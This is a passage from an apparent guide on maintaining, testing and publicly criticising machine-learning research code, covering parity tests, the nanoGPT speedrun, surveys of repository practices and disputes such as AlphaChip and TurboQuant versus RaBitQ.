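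> This note describes commit 4f2a91c as of 5 December 2026. This is the official code, written by the paper's authors. It doesn't include weights. The program uses an existing language model, which you download separately. An outside programmer reproduced the result, getting 89% on the 200 benchmark questions, averaged over five seeds. The paper reports 90%. A baseline with the same examples and number of attempts gets 88%. The program is known to fail on long contracts, where it drops the last pages without warning. A charity measured 62% on its own clients' contracts. The program has not been tested on contracts in other languages.

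Such a note would have made the charity's trial unnecessary. It is still the maintainer's own account, so each number should link to a log that readers can inspect. The date and commit matter because the code will change and maintainers may forget to update the note.

### Parity tests

A port is a program that someone has rewritten for another library or programming language. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running published models, consists largely of ports. A port can leave out an operation and still write fluent text, so reading a few of its answers isn't enough. The library's maintainers ask for a parity test, which checks that the new program gives the same outputs as the original within a stated tolerance. Hugging Face's guide for people adding a model describes the procedure roughly as follows:

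1. The contributor gets the original program running, loads its published weights and gives it a short, fixed input, such as a list of eight token numbers.
2. The contributor writes the new version, plus a conversion script that copies each weight from the original file to its place in the new model. A weight that doesn't fit, or that has nowhere to go, points to a mistake.
3. The contributor switches off dropout, a training technique that ignores random parts of the model, because it would make the outputs differ on every run.
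4. Both programs receive the same input. The contributor compares the numbers that come out, before any program turns them into text. They have to agree to within 0.001.
5. If they don't, the contributor compares the outputs after each layer of the model. The first layer that disagrees is the place to look for the error.
6. The contributor saves some of the expected numbers in an automatic test, which fails if a later change breaks the model.

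The test compares scores instead of text because a port can produce the same word as the original even when its scores are wrong. If the original gives a token a score of 2.4310, a port that gives 2.4314 passes and one that gives 2.4390 fails. The test must allow a small difference because two correct programs may round differently.

A parity test is strong evidence for the second check, that the code matches the described method, but only if the original code matches it too, because a faithful port copies the original's bugs. The test covers only the inputs that the contributor tried, so a run on eight tokens won't reveal a fault that appears after 2,000. Running a model also doesn't test its training code. Finally, the test requires the original weights. Philip Wang could not have run it on PaLM + RLHF, because Google had never released PaLM.

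### Learning curves and single-file code

If a program trains a model, a maintainer can compare its learning curve, a graph of the model's score during training, with that of another implementation. If both implementations are correct, their scores should improve at about the same rate and reach about the same level, allowing for random variation between runs.

The documentation for CleanRL, a collection of reinforcement-learning programs, gives the command for each experiment, the resulting learning curves and links to the logged runs. CleanRL also puts each variant of an algorithm in a single file, so a reader can follow the whole method without searching through a library. Its version of PPO for Atari games is about 340 lines long and includes the details that the original paper left out.

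The drawback is that many of the files contain the same routines. *Position* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025), a paper arguing for better software engineering in machine learning, points out that whoever finds a bug in copied code has to fix every copy by hand.

Stable-Baselines3, by contrast, is a library whose parts share code, and users call it from their own programs. Its developers reported in 2021 that they had compared their implementations with reference code and that automatic tests covered 95% of the library. Coverage measures how much of the code runs during the tests, not whether the tests would detect a wrong result. A test that only checks that training finishes could run a faulty line and still pass.

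The lead developers of both projects, Shengyi Huang and Antonin Raffin, co-wrote the blog post on PPO's 37 implementation details with three others, yet their projects treat time limits differently. CleanRL's PPO follows OpenAI's in treating the end of the time limit like a failure, while Stable-Baselines3 adds the reward that the agent could still have expected. Their curves may therefore differ on a task with a time limit even though both programs work as intended. If maintainers publish their curves and keep their code readable, others can see the difference and trace it to the line that causes it.

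### The nanoGPT speedrun

Maintainers can also invite strangers to beat their code. *Modded-NanoGPT* hosts an open competition, usually called the nanoGPT speedrun, to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Lower losses are better. A loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27:

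e^(−3.28) ≈ 0.038

The target comes from one of Karpathy's programs, which took 45 minutes to reach it. Because the target and hardware are fixed, a new training method counts as an improvement only if it reaches the target in less time. The method is compared with the current record, so a poorly tuned baseline can't make it look better than it is.

Entrants submit their code and the logs of their runs. The rules published in early 2025 forbid changes to the order or content of the data and require an average loss of at most 3.28. Because runs vary by chance, entrants must supply enough of them to show that the average meets this limit at a significance level of 0.01. If the true average were exactly 3.28, results this good would occur at most 1% of the time.

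Suppose an entrant's runs average 3.2785, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. The test divides the margin below the target by the standard error:

With 4 runs: (3.28 − 3.2785) / (0.0015 / √4) = 2.0

With 10 runs: (3.28 − 3.2785) / (0.0015 / √10) = 3.2

With four runs, there is about a 7% chance of getting a result like this by luck, so the entry fails. With ten runs, the chance falls below 1%, and the entry passes. Few papers on training methods meet a standard like this.

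The test is less reliable when people try many ideas. If someone tests a hundred variants that are exactly on the target, about one should pass by luck. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents made about 10,000 runs on a related track that counts training steps, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A 2% gain chosen from that many runs needs confirmation with new seeds.

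The maintainers also retime records when conditions change. In 2025, new timing rules raised one record from 176 seconds to 179.8, and a newer version of PyTorch then raised it to 180.8. If they had kept the lower time, the next entrant's improvement would have looked smaller than it was.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists those since January 2025. The table shows some of them.

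| Record | Main change |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes (May 2024) | Starting point |
| 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and a different way of encoding word positions |
| 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| 7.8 minutes | Less precise arithmetic in part of the model, after several other changes |
| 3.6 minutes (January 2025) | Many further changes |
| 39.9 seconds | At least six changes submitted together |
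| 6.7 seconds (October 2026) | A lookup table of the training text |

That is a speed-up of about 400 times in under two and a half years. Much of it came from dozens of changes that each saved 1% or 2%. When *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months* described these changes in 2025, many of them had been published only in the repository.

The latest record needs careful interpretation because some of the held-out text also appears in the training text. Herman Brunborg noticed that the computer's ordinary processors were mostly idle, and used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For any short sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On held-out passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in the table's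 source, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6. Brunborg's model had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, which means that it typically gave the right token a probability above 80%. Most of the overall gain, though, came from common phrases and other ordinary text.

The model reaches the 3.28 target only with the lookup table attached. Looking things up is a legitimate way to predict text, but the record isn't evidence that a network on its own can learn the same amount six times as fast.

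A list of records is also a poor guide to which changes helped. The step to 39.9 seconds combined a new optimizer, a smaller model, less precise arithmetic and several other changes, and the list gives one time for all of them. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), on a similar contest for models that learn from databases, warns that its records are "not controlled comparisons". Its researchers ran a separate experiment with matched settings and several seeds to find out which changes helped. They also tested the method on a database left out of training. Their own record showed a limit of timed contests. The program passed the target at the first scheduled measurement, and measuring the score took 60% of the recorded time, so further improvements to the training method would have barely changed the result.

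### From a small model to a large one

The speedrun model has about 124 million parameters, while some leading models have over a trillion. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, which analysed the contest when the total speed-up was about 30 times, found that the gains were similar for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for small models. This is encouraging evidence that the gains hold across a twelvefold range of size. But the analysis doesn't cover the last two records in the table, and the largest models are nearly a thousand times bigger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

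Some of the tricks probably work only at one size, such as a learning rate tuned for this exact model. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that certain innovations are unlikely to scale. The analysis also suggests that entrants may have fitted their methods to the benchmark. Muon came out of the speedrun, and in tests by Wen and colleagues, its lead over a well-tuned AdamW shrank as models grew. A speedrun record is a good reason to test a method on a larger model, but it is weak evidence that the method will work there.

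### How many repositories have tests and fixed versions?

The projects above are unusual. To see what ordinary researchers do, Wolter and Veeramacheneni searched the repositories linked from ICML papers between 2014 and 2024, and from NeurIPS and ICLR papers in 2024. They looked for files and folders associated with good practice, such as a folder named "tests". The 2024 sample alone has 3,474 repositories.

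In 2024, 95% of the ICML repositories had a README, but only 39.2% had one of the two usual files listing the required libraries. About half had a licence. Without one, GitHub's terms let others view and fork the code but not otherwise use it. Roughly a quarter came as a package that others could install with one command. Test folders and automatic workflows were rare at all three conferences. NeurIPS asks for a list of libraries in the guide it sends authors, but its papers' repositories were no more likely to include one than those from the other two conferences.

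These counts are rough. The search would miss tests kept somewhere else or libraries listed in another file, and a folder named "tests" may contain very little. The search also covered the repositories as they stood in 2025, not at the time of each conference.

*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) reports on 380 repositories in one area of applied machine learning and statistics:

| Practice | Share of repositories |
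|---|---|
| Lists the required libraries | 37.6% |
| Gives versions for them | 21.6% |
| Has tests | 3.9% |
| States the hardware needed | 8.4% |

Only about 15 of the 380 programs had any tests. Of the 286 that used random numbers, 64.3% fixed the seed. Researchers seem more willing to fix a seed so that their result can be repeated than to write a test that might show the result is wrong, although fixing a seed is also much less work.

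Pinning a library means specifying its exact version. The entry "numpy==1.26.4" makes the installer fetch only that release, while "numpy>=1.26.4" also allows later ones. Python's standard installer can write out a full list of pinned versions with one command, so difficulty doesn't explain the low rates. However, old versions stop receiving security fixes and eventually stop installing on new machines. A maintainer can keep one pinned list for reproducing the paper's results and a looser one for people who want to build on the code.

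A looser dependency list is safe only if the tests would detect a harmful update. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes a way to check this. A program changes "==" to ">=" for one library, installs both versions of the environment, confirms that the library changed, and then runs the project's own checks. The paper cites earlier work by Hejderup and Gousios, who planted artificial faults in the libraries used by Java projects and found that the projects' tests often missed them.

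### ReproBridge and saved repairs

Someone who gets a broken repository working usually doesn't share the fix. They install an older library, correct a file path, and work out which settings the paper used, and then the next person has to repeat the same work.

In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if these repairs stay with the code. They randomly sampled ICML 2026 spotlight papers with public code, then dropped those with missing files, very high computing costs or closed models, which left 36. Five people, with help from coding agents, separately tried to reproduce each of 1,463 scores for the papers' own methods, taken from the main results tables.

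The five results also determined how close was close enough. If they averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the acceptable distance from the average would be:

2.776 × 0.5 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 1.5

The 2.776 is a standard statistical multiplier for a 95% range based on five results. Any score from 78.5 to 81.5 would count as a match. The team always allowed at least 1% on either side, so that a very stable program wouldn't fail over a rounding difference. A score above the range also failed, since it too suggested that something had changed.

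By this rule, 1,029 of the 1,463 published scores (70.3%) were reproduced. For another 12.5%, the code ran but the results didn't match. Missing files or faulty code blocked 12.7%, and the rest needed too much computing or restricted access. The 70.3% rate is for individual scores, so it can't be compared with the earlier rates for whole papers.

An AI system then repaired each repository and added instructions for building the software environment, a script to launch each experiment, and a guide explaining every choice. For one project, the guide includes a check for datasets that load empty without causing an error, a fault that someone might spend a day finding and never document.

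Four AI models tried to reproduce the 1,029 scores in new sessions, starting from either the original code or the repaired package. With the repaired package, their average success rate rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, and the cost of using the models fell by 19.7%. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9, so much of the original gap came from how well they filled in missing details. Removing the repaired code or the environment instructions from the package hurt results the most.

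The experiment excluded scores that the human testers could not reproduce, so the 92.6% doesn't apply to research code in general. The savings don't account for the resources used to make the packages, which are worth making only if enough people use them. Nobody checked whether the baselines were fair, so the packages could make an unfair comparison easier to repeat. A maintainer can still get some of the benefit without an AI system. When a user reports a fix in an issue, the maintainer can add it to the instructions that same day.

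### Code review and automatic tests

Many projects rely on a maintainer reading each proposed change. *What Is Code Review For?*, a post on a programmer's blog, argues that this is a poor way to find bugs because reviewers overlook faults they aren't looking for and lose concentration after about 400 lines. The post recommends automated tests for logical errors and other tools for formatting, common mistakes and security problems. If reviewers keep seeing the same kind of bug, they should add a test for it. Human review is then mainly for sharing knowledge within the team.

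Tests repeat the same checks after every change, so they catch a fault that returns two years later. Even a small test on a tiny model would have exposed the gradient accumulation bug.

But the post goes too far for research code. Whoever writes a test has to know the right answer, and the worst mistakes often come from not knowing it. A team that fills in missing values using the test set may write a test confirming that its code does so. Someone has to read the code to catch that mistake, which is more realistic when the program is short. CleanRL's PPO fits within the 400-line limit, as does each of nanoGPT's two main files, at about 300 lines.

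The post applies its argument even more strongly to code written by AI. A human colleague learns from a reviewer's comments, so the reviewer can worry less about a particular mistake over time. The post argues that a language model doesn't learn this way, so maintainers should turn each mistake into a test that the model's next attempt has to pass. This is good advice whether or not the model remembers anything. But if the same model writes the code and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so a maintainer should get the expected result from another source, such as the original program or a calculation by hand.

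### Rules for AI-written contributions

Coding agents have also increased the number of proposals maintainers receive. Someone can produce a plausible pull request in minutes without understanding the project, and a maintainer may need an hour to discover that it solves the wrong problem. Since 2025, several projects have written rules about this, which fall into three main kinds.

The mildest rule for AI-written contributions is to require disclosure. In August 2025 Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, began requiring contributors to say whether they had used AI. The maintainers of llama.cpp, widely used software for running language models on ordinary computers, also ask contributors to review the code themselves and be able to explain every line. They reject pull requests that are mostly AI-written. These rules depend on honesty, because nobody can reliably tell from a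 few lines of code whether a person or an AI wrote them. The requirement to explain the code is easier to enforce, since a maintainer can ask the contributor about it.

Vouching is a judgement of the person rather than the code. In early 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, Ghostty's creator, released a system called Vouch, in which a trusted member has to approve newcomers before they can take part in chosen areas of a project. Members can also block someone by denouncing them. Projects can share their lists, so one approval may count in several projects.

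Some maintainers have stopped accepting outside code. In January 2026, the maintainers of the drawing tool tldraw announced that they would automatically close pull requests from outsiders but still accept bug reports. In February 2026, GitHub added settings that let any project turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators.

None of these rules establishes that a contribution is correct, because a trusted member can submit a bug and a stranger using AI can fix one. The rules save attention, which is reasonable when volunteers have little to spare, but they can exclude a student who has found out why a published score doesn't reproduce. For research code, keeping the issue tracker open matters more than accepting patches, because a report with a log and a commit number is evidence for everyone who visits the repository, even if the maintainer never acts on it.

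### The cost to unpaid maintainers

Most research code belongs to people whose careers depend on their next paper. Wolter and Veeramacheneni concede that skipping tests and documentation saves time and can get a paper out sooner than a rival's. Tests also become slow and expensive if they have to train a model. The two researchers warn that "a mindless test crusade" could lead authors to withhold their code. That would be worse, since outsiders can at least read and repair untested code.

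Popularity adds to a maintainer's workload. If a project receives 20 pull requests a week and each takes half an hour to review, the maintainer spends ten unpaid hours a week on review before fixing anything. Companies that build products on the code could reasonably pay for some of this work or supply computers for testing.

It therefore makes sense to ask more of some projects than of others. A status note, a pinned list of libraries and the exact command for the main result take an afternoon at most, and every author who publishes a score can manage them. A small test of the new part of the method may take another day. Parity tests and repeated training runs make sense for libraries such as Transformers and Stable-Baselines3, where one mistake affects many other projects. An author who has no time even to answer questions can archive the repository on GitHub, which makes it read-only and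 shows visitors that nobody is maintaining it.

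## How should research code be criticised in public?

Anyone who finds that a published result doesn't hold up can announce it within minutes, but the announcement is useful only if others can check it and the original authors can answer it. A careless criticism can end a sound line of research or damage the reputation of someone who made an ordinary mistake. Machine-learning researchers have no agreed procedure for criticising code in public, but past disputes suggest some sensible rules.

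### Rules for critics

A critic should start with a minimal failing example, the smallest program and input that show the fault. The PyTorch user who worked out the gradient accumulation bug needed only two sequences, of 7 and 10 tokens. Anyone could repeat that calculation in a few minutes, whereas a complaint that "training gives bad results" leaves the maintainers to search thousands of lines. Reducing the example also protects the critic, who may discover that the fault is in their own setup.

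A critic should state which commit, weights, library versions and hardware they used. Otherwise the authors may reply that the code works, and both sides may be right because they ran different setups.

The next step is to send the authors the example and give them a deadline to reply, perhaps two or three weeks away. Authors often know the missing detail, and Raff reproduced most of the papers whose authors answered him. Without a deadline, authors could hold up the criticism forever by not replying. If they do reply, the critic should publish the reply, with their permission if it came in a private email, so that readers don't have to rely on the critic's summary.

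Critics also need to separate error from fraud. Fraud depends on what someone knew and intended, and a failed re-run is no evidence of either. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 30 papers, 20 of them submissions to ICLR 2027, that contain placeholder results, blanks or instructions to insert real measurements. One has tables labelled "simulated placeholder results". Shah checked each paper by hand and left out ambiguous cases. The word "fabrications" in his title is still less careful than his text, where he warns that the papers' wording doesn't establish whether the experiments took place or whether anyone meant to mislead. An author may have put in the real numbers and forgotten to delete the old caption.

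Critics have to correct their own mistakes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on refutations, recall a critique of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a method meant to stop subtly altered pictures from fooling image-recognition models. The critics first reported that the defence failed, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A correction should appear wherever the original criticism did, because people who read the first version may not look anywhere else.

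### Papers Without Code

In February 2021 a Reddit user called ContributionSecure14 spent a week implementing a paper to use as a baseline, failed to reproduce its results, and then learned that several others had failed too. The next day the user set up a website, Papers Without Code, to save others from losing time in the same way. TechTalks' *One researcher’s mission to encourage reproducibility in machine learning* (2021) describes the procedure. Researchers submitted a paper they couldn't reproduce, with details of the attempt such as how long it had taken. The site then asked the paper's authors for code or an explanation, and listed the paper only if they didn't reply in reasonable time.

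The threat of being listed on a site for non-reproducible machine learning papers seems to have had some effect. According to *Spotlight on Unreproducible Results*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the site had received more than ten submissions and posted six, and two authors had uploaded code. In Slashdot's discussion *Furious AI Researcher Creates Site Shaming Non-Reproducible Machine Learning Papers*, one reader noticed that code for a listed paper had appeared two days earlier. Another entry showed the limits of the approach, because its authors had supplied their code but running it with their own settings didn't reproduce their results.

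In its article, DeepLearning.AI supported the idea but objected that the site had no transparent review process and no public list of reviewers, so someone could use it to demean researchers unfairly. The anonymous founder said that protecting authors' reputations was the top priority. The Slashdot discussion suggests that this was hard to do. One commenter treated a listing as proof that a named researcher was running a scam, although it showed only that somebody had failed to reproduce a paper and hadn't received enough help.

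Some authors also can't release code because it depends on their employer's data or computers. The founder said they should then work closely with anyone trying to reproduce the paper, which is reasonable but takes time many authors don't have. The site doesn't seem to have become a lasting institution, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't mention it when they reviewed similar earlier efforts in 2025.

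### Google's chip-placement method

The dispute over AlphaChip, a Google program that helps to lay out computer chips, began with a paper in *Nature* in June 2021. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory units, and far more standard cells, which are tiny. Designers try to arrange them so that the wires are short and don't crowd together. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie used reinforcement learning to place the macros one at a time, with a reward based on quick estimates of wire length and crowding. The team pre-trained the program on other chips before using it on a new one. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts.

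Google released code for the method in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. The release didn't include the pre-trained weights or Google's own chip designs, and part of the program came only in compiled form, which people can run but can't easily read. Andrew Kahng, who had written a favourable commentary for *Nature* in 2021, led a group at the University of California, San Diego, that rebuilt the missing parts and prepared public test circuits.

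The group published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* in March 2023. In most of its tests, Google's method did worse than simulated annealing or Cadence's commercial software. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts changes for the worse less and less often. The group also found that the program's reward was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. The released code also used positions from a layout that commercial software had already produced, a step the *Nature* paper hadn't described.

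In *That Chip Has Sailed* (November 2024), Google's researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean objected that the San Diego group had not pre-trained the program. The *Nature* experiments had pre-trained it on 20 chip blocks. The group had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. The Google researchers added that the group had stopped training too early and tested the method on older types of chip.

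The critics answered that Google hadn't given them what they needed. In Circuit Training's documentation, Google reported results for an example circuit without pre-training and explained that it couldn't share the pre-trained model at that time. Google's researchers replied that the code had always allowed pre-training, so outsiders could have pre-trained on other circuits. Both points are fair. The group could have tried pre-training on public designs, but a failure would have led to an argument about whether those designs were good enough.

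*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023 warning readers that people had questioned its performance claims, and Kahng's commentary was retracted the same month. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Google also released weights pre-trained on 20 blocks and said that it had used the method for three generations of its AI chips. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, repeated and extended the criticism in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. Google's researchers pointed out that Synopsys sells competing software, which is a reason to check Markov's evidence carefully, but they also have an interest in the outcome.

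The San Diego study is good evidence that someone who downloaded Google's code in 2022 and trained it from scratch on similar circuits would have been better off with older methods. It is much weaker evidence about the method in the *Nature* paper, which included pre-training. Google's use of the method in its own chips isn't an independent test, because outsiders can't see the layouts that the method's results were compared with. The fairest test would start from the released weights, use modern circuits that both sides accept, and give simulated annealing the same computing time.

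### When a failed reproduction counts against the original

How much a failure should count depends on how likely the attempt was to fail even if the original claim was true. Suppose a reader initially considers a claim equally likely to be true or false. An outsider then rewrites the method from the paper without any help. Details are often missing, so suppose this fails 40% of the time for true claims and 95% of the time for false ones. After a failure, the chance that the claim is true is:

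0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

Now suppose the outsider has the authors' code, data, weights and advice, so that an attempt to reproduce a true claim fails only 5% of the time:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 5%

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the same failure can be a mild warning in one case and nearly decisive in another. Several failures are stronger evidence than one, as long as they have different possible causes. Three unrelated failures of the first kind would reduce the chance to about 7%. But if all three outsiders lacked the same unpublished setting, the second and third failures would add almost no evidence.

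The failed attempt to reproduce AlphaChip lacked a component that the original paper had described as important, so it is weak evidence against the full method. But authors can't withhold a component and then expect others to believe the result. If no outside researcher can properly test the method, the claim remains unconfirmed, even if the authors can explain every failed attempt.

A failed reproduction is more informative if the critic's setup has already given the right score for an established method. The original claim also has to be specific enough to be disproved. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data. Its developers called it private without defining the term, so Carlini argued that nobody could write a paper showing that it wasn't.

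### TurboQuant and RaBitQ

In a dispute that became public in March 2026, the critics had developed the baseline themselves. AI systems store text as vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Quantization saves memory by storing each number with fewer bits. For example, 4 bits allow only 16 different values. RaBitQ, which Jianyang Gao and Cheng Long published in 2024, first applies the same random rotation to all the vectors. This tends to spread a vector's length across all its numbers, so the same rounding rules work for every vector.

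Google's *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, April 2025) also starts with a random rotation, then uses the known distribution of the rotated numbers to choose the values they are rounded to. ICLR accepted the paper in January 2026, and Google promoted it widely in March, claiming that the method cut memory use at least sixfold with "zero accuracy loss".

The first of Gao's three complaints in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ* was about credit. Gao said the Google paper had described RaBitQ without its rotation step, even after an ICLR reviewer pointed out the similarity. The TurboQuant team replied by email that random rotation was a standard technique and that it couldn't cite everyone who used it. In a later public reply, summarised in Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, TurboQuant's second author, Majid Daliri, said the new part was the exact distribution and the best rounding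 for it. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of copying, but it doesn't justify leaving the main step out of a description of the closest rival.

RaBitQ's developers had also missed some earlier work. DRIVE (2021) and EDEN (2022) already combined random rotation with quantization, for a different use. Their developers pointed this out in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026), and Gao's team now cites both methods.

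The second complaint was about theory. TurboQuant called RaBitQ's guarantees "suboptimal", although Gao's team had published a proof that they were optimal. RaBitQ's guarantees limit how often a large error can occur. TurboQuant limits only the variance, the average squared error. With that limit alone, reducing the chance of a large error from 1% to 0.01% requires a variance 100 times smaller. This takes about 3.3 more bits per number, since each extra bit cuts the variance to roughly a quarter. With RaBitQ's stronger guarantee, about half a bit more is enough. According to Machine Heart, Daliri accepted that a proof in RaBitQ's appendix gives the strict limit and promised to correct the paper.

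The third complaint, about speed, is the most serious for readers of the code. *TurboQuant* (2025) reports these times, in seconds:

| Numbers per vector | RaBitQ | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 597.25 | 0.0007 |
| 1,536 | 2,267.59 | 0.0013 |
| 3,072 | 3,957.19 | 0.0021 |

In the paper's table, TurboQuant appears more than a million times as fast as RaBitQ on the longer vectors. But Daliri had told Gao by email in May 2025 that the RaBitQ tests used a single processor core with parallel processing switched off. They also used Daliri's own Python translation instead of the official C++ code, while TurboQuant ran on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. The paper didn't disclose the difference. Daliri later replied that speed wasn't central to the contribution, which may be true, but the table is still misleading.

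Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, ran both methods again, named the versions and released their code. With both on an A100, RaBitQ was 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. TurboQuant's own released code was also up to about 100 times slower than the published times. A rough calculation suggests that something is wrong with those times. Rotating 100,000 vectors of 3,072 numbers with a full matrix takes:

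2 × 100,000 × 3,072² ≈ 1.9 trillion operations

An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI, so the rotation alone should take at least 0.006 seconds. The published time for the whole job is 0.0021 seconds. The team may have left out the rotation, or its program may have stopped the timer before the processor had finished.

The re-run also tested whether a language model could find a fact hidden in a long document when its working memory was compressed. Without compression, the model scored 0.987 out of 1. At 3.5 bits per number, it scored 0.977 with RaBitQ and 0.962 with TurboQuant. At 2.5 bits, it scored 0.951 with RaBitQ and 0.709 with TurboQuant. On a broader set of long-text tasks, RaBitQ led by less than one point out of 100 at 2.5 bits.

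These results come from a rival team, Gao and colleagues, who had to repair TurboQuant's code before it would run. The released code depended on an unpublished package and had several bugs. The TurboQuant paper didn't specify which of its two variants it had used, so the team chose the one they expected to do better. Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They note that the search accuracy Google reported for RaBitQ was more than one standard deviation below their own average, but about one run in six would fall that low by chance.

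Gao calls the speed comparison deliberately unfair. The emails, as Gao quotes them, are evidence that at least one TurboQuant author knew about the unequal hardware months before the team submitted the paper to ICLR. Failing to disclose the difference after that is worse than an oversight, but it doesn't prove that anyone designed the test to make RaBitQ look slow.

The two sides also disagree about the timing. According to Machine Heart's summary of the reply, the critics raised the issues only after TurboQuant became famous. Gao dates the first private complaint to May 2025, a message to ICLR's programme chairs to November, and the public statement to March 2026. By then the TurboQuant team had promised to correct the second and third problems, but only after the conference.

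### Testing an announcement against what the company released

A critic can sometimes test a claim without access to the product. Prothean Systems announced that it had surpassed human-level AI and solved "all 400 tasks" of ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds. It invited researchers to verify this but hadn't published the code they would need, so a software engineer compared the announcement with the benchmark's documentation, the company's white paper and its online demonstration.

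ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, not 400. The download address in the company's instructions didn't exist. The company advertised a demonstration with "no servers", but typing a question into it sent requests to Wikipedia and an online database. The white paper described a nine-stage compression system, but the demonstration made one call to a free library based on an algorithm from 1984. Another feature was supposed to measure how closely two ideas were related. It counted the letters in the two words and kept the last digit of the total, so "cat" would be as close to "dog" as to "tax".

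The white paper's formula for a "transcendence score" had a simpler fault. It multiplied a weighted average of four qualities by 1.618 and kept only the part after the decimal point. An average of 0.61 therefore gives a score of 0.99, but a better average of 0.63 gives 0.02.

Each of these criticisms is a minimal failing example, because readers can check it against a public page or with a few lines of arithmetic. The criticisms don't show what the unreleased code does, and a company may put a simplified version online. But a company that announces a 100% score on a test that doesn't exist has no evidence for that score. The engineer said that public criticism wouldn't have been justified for one person working alone, but that this was apparently a group looking for investors.

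### A conference track for refutations

Gao's complaint to ICLR's chairs in November 2025 got no response. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued earlier that year that the large machine-learning conferences have no proper way to correct a paper after accepting it. Journals can attach a correction or retract a paper, but conferences leave that decision to the authors. The group proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and a link from each criticised paper to the critique.

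One of the group's examples is a formula from an influential OpenAI paper. It estimates how much a language model's behaviour changes when a program takes n of its answers and keeps the best. The formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 0.64 for four answers. But if the model always writes the same answer, keeping the best of four changes nothing, so the correct value is 0. The formula gives only an upper limit, which other researchers had been treating as the exact value.

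Critics also questioned an assumption behind several papers that had predicted AI models would quickly deteriorate as they learned from text written by earlier models. The experiments trained each new model only on the previous one's output and discarded the original human text. When the critics kept the human text and added the synthetic text to it, the models deteriorated little or not at all. Even if the original experiments were all reproducible, they could still be a poor guide to the future.

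Reviewers for the track would look for sound evidence, criticism of something central, a constructive tone, and a target influential enough to matter. They would reject papers that only dispute who deserves credit, so Gao's first complaint would fail on its own, while the other two would probably pass. The group's own examples don't fit this rule perfectly. In one, Francesco Orabona, who co-wrote the proposal, complains that a prize-winning paper on training methods repeated results from eight years earlier. Group members also wrote several of the other critiques, and they acknowledge that each story probably has another side.

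The proposal lists several possible abuses, including nitpicking, personal attacks and coordinated campaigns against well-known researchers. A refutation could also be wrong and discredit good work. As safeguards, the original authors would have a formal chance to respond, and difficult cases could go through several rounds of review. These measures would help, but the original authors have a stake in the outcome and could use extra rounds to delay it.

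Some researchers may think the track unnecessary because conferences already accept critiques and have given one an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers often don't care whether an older paper was wrong. Finding qualified reviewers is a harder problem, since they are already scarce. Requiring critiques to target influential papers would limit submissions, but a faulty paper with a few dozen readers would still go uncorrected.

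NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track but didn't create the new track for 2026. It made the reproducibility challenge an official track and also adopted two partial substitutes. The evaluations and datasets track accepts empirical audits and negative results. NeurIPS (2026) also lets authors label an ordinary submission "Negative Results", but the reviewing guidelines require the result to be surprising and to change how people understand an important question. A careful demonstration that one paper used a badly tuned baseline might not qualify, since few experts would be surprised.

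### Where to publish a criticism

Most criticism will therefore continue to appear outside conference proceedings. The main channels have different weaknesses.

| Channel | Speed | Fairness | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Days, or never if the authors don't reply | Authors can fix a mistake before anyone blames them, but outsiders can't check what either side says | None, unless someone publishes the messages |
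| Issue thread | Minutes to post | Other users can test the report, but the repository's owner controls the discussion | Good, unless the owner deletes the thread or the repository |
| OpenReview comment | Minutes, while comments are open | Authors can answer on the same page, but few people read it | Good, because it stays with the paper |
| Social media | Minutes | Attention depends on the critic's following, and arguments easily become personal | Poor, because posts are hard to find later |

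It is best to raise a problem privately first, but with a deadline. Gao set none, and ten months passed between the first complaint and the public statement. In that time, ICLR accepted the paper and Google advertised it to millions of people. A critic who gets no useful reply within about a month should post the evidence where readers of the paper will find it.

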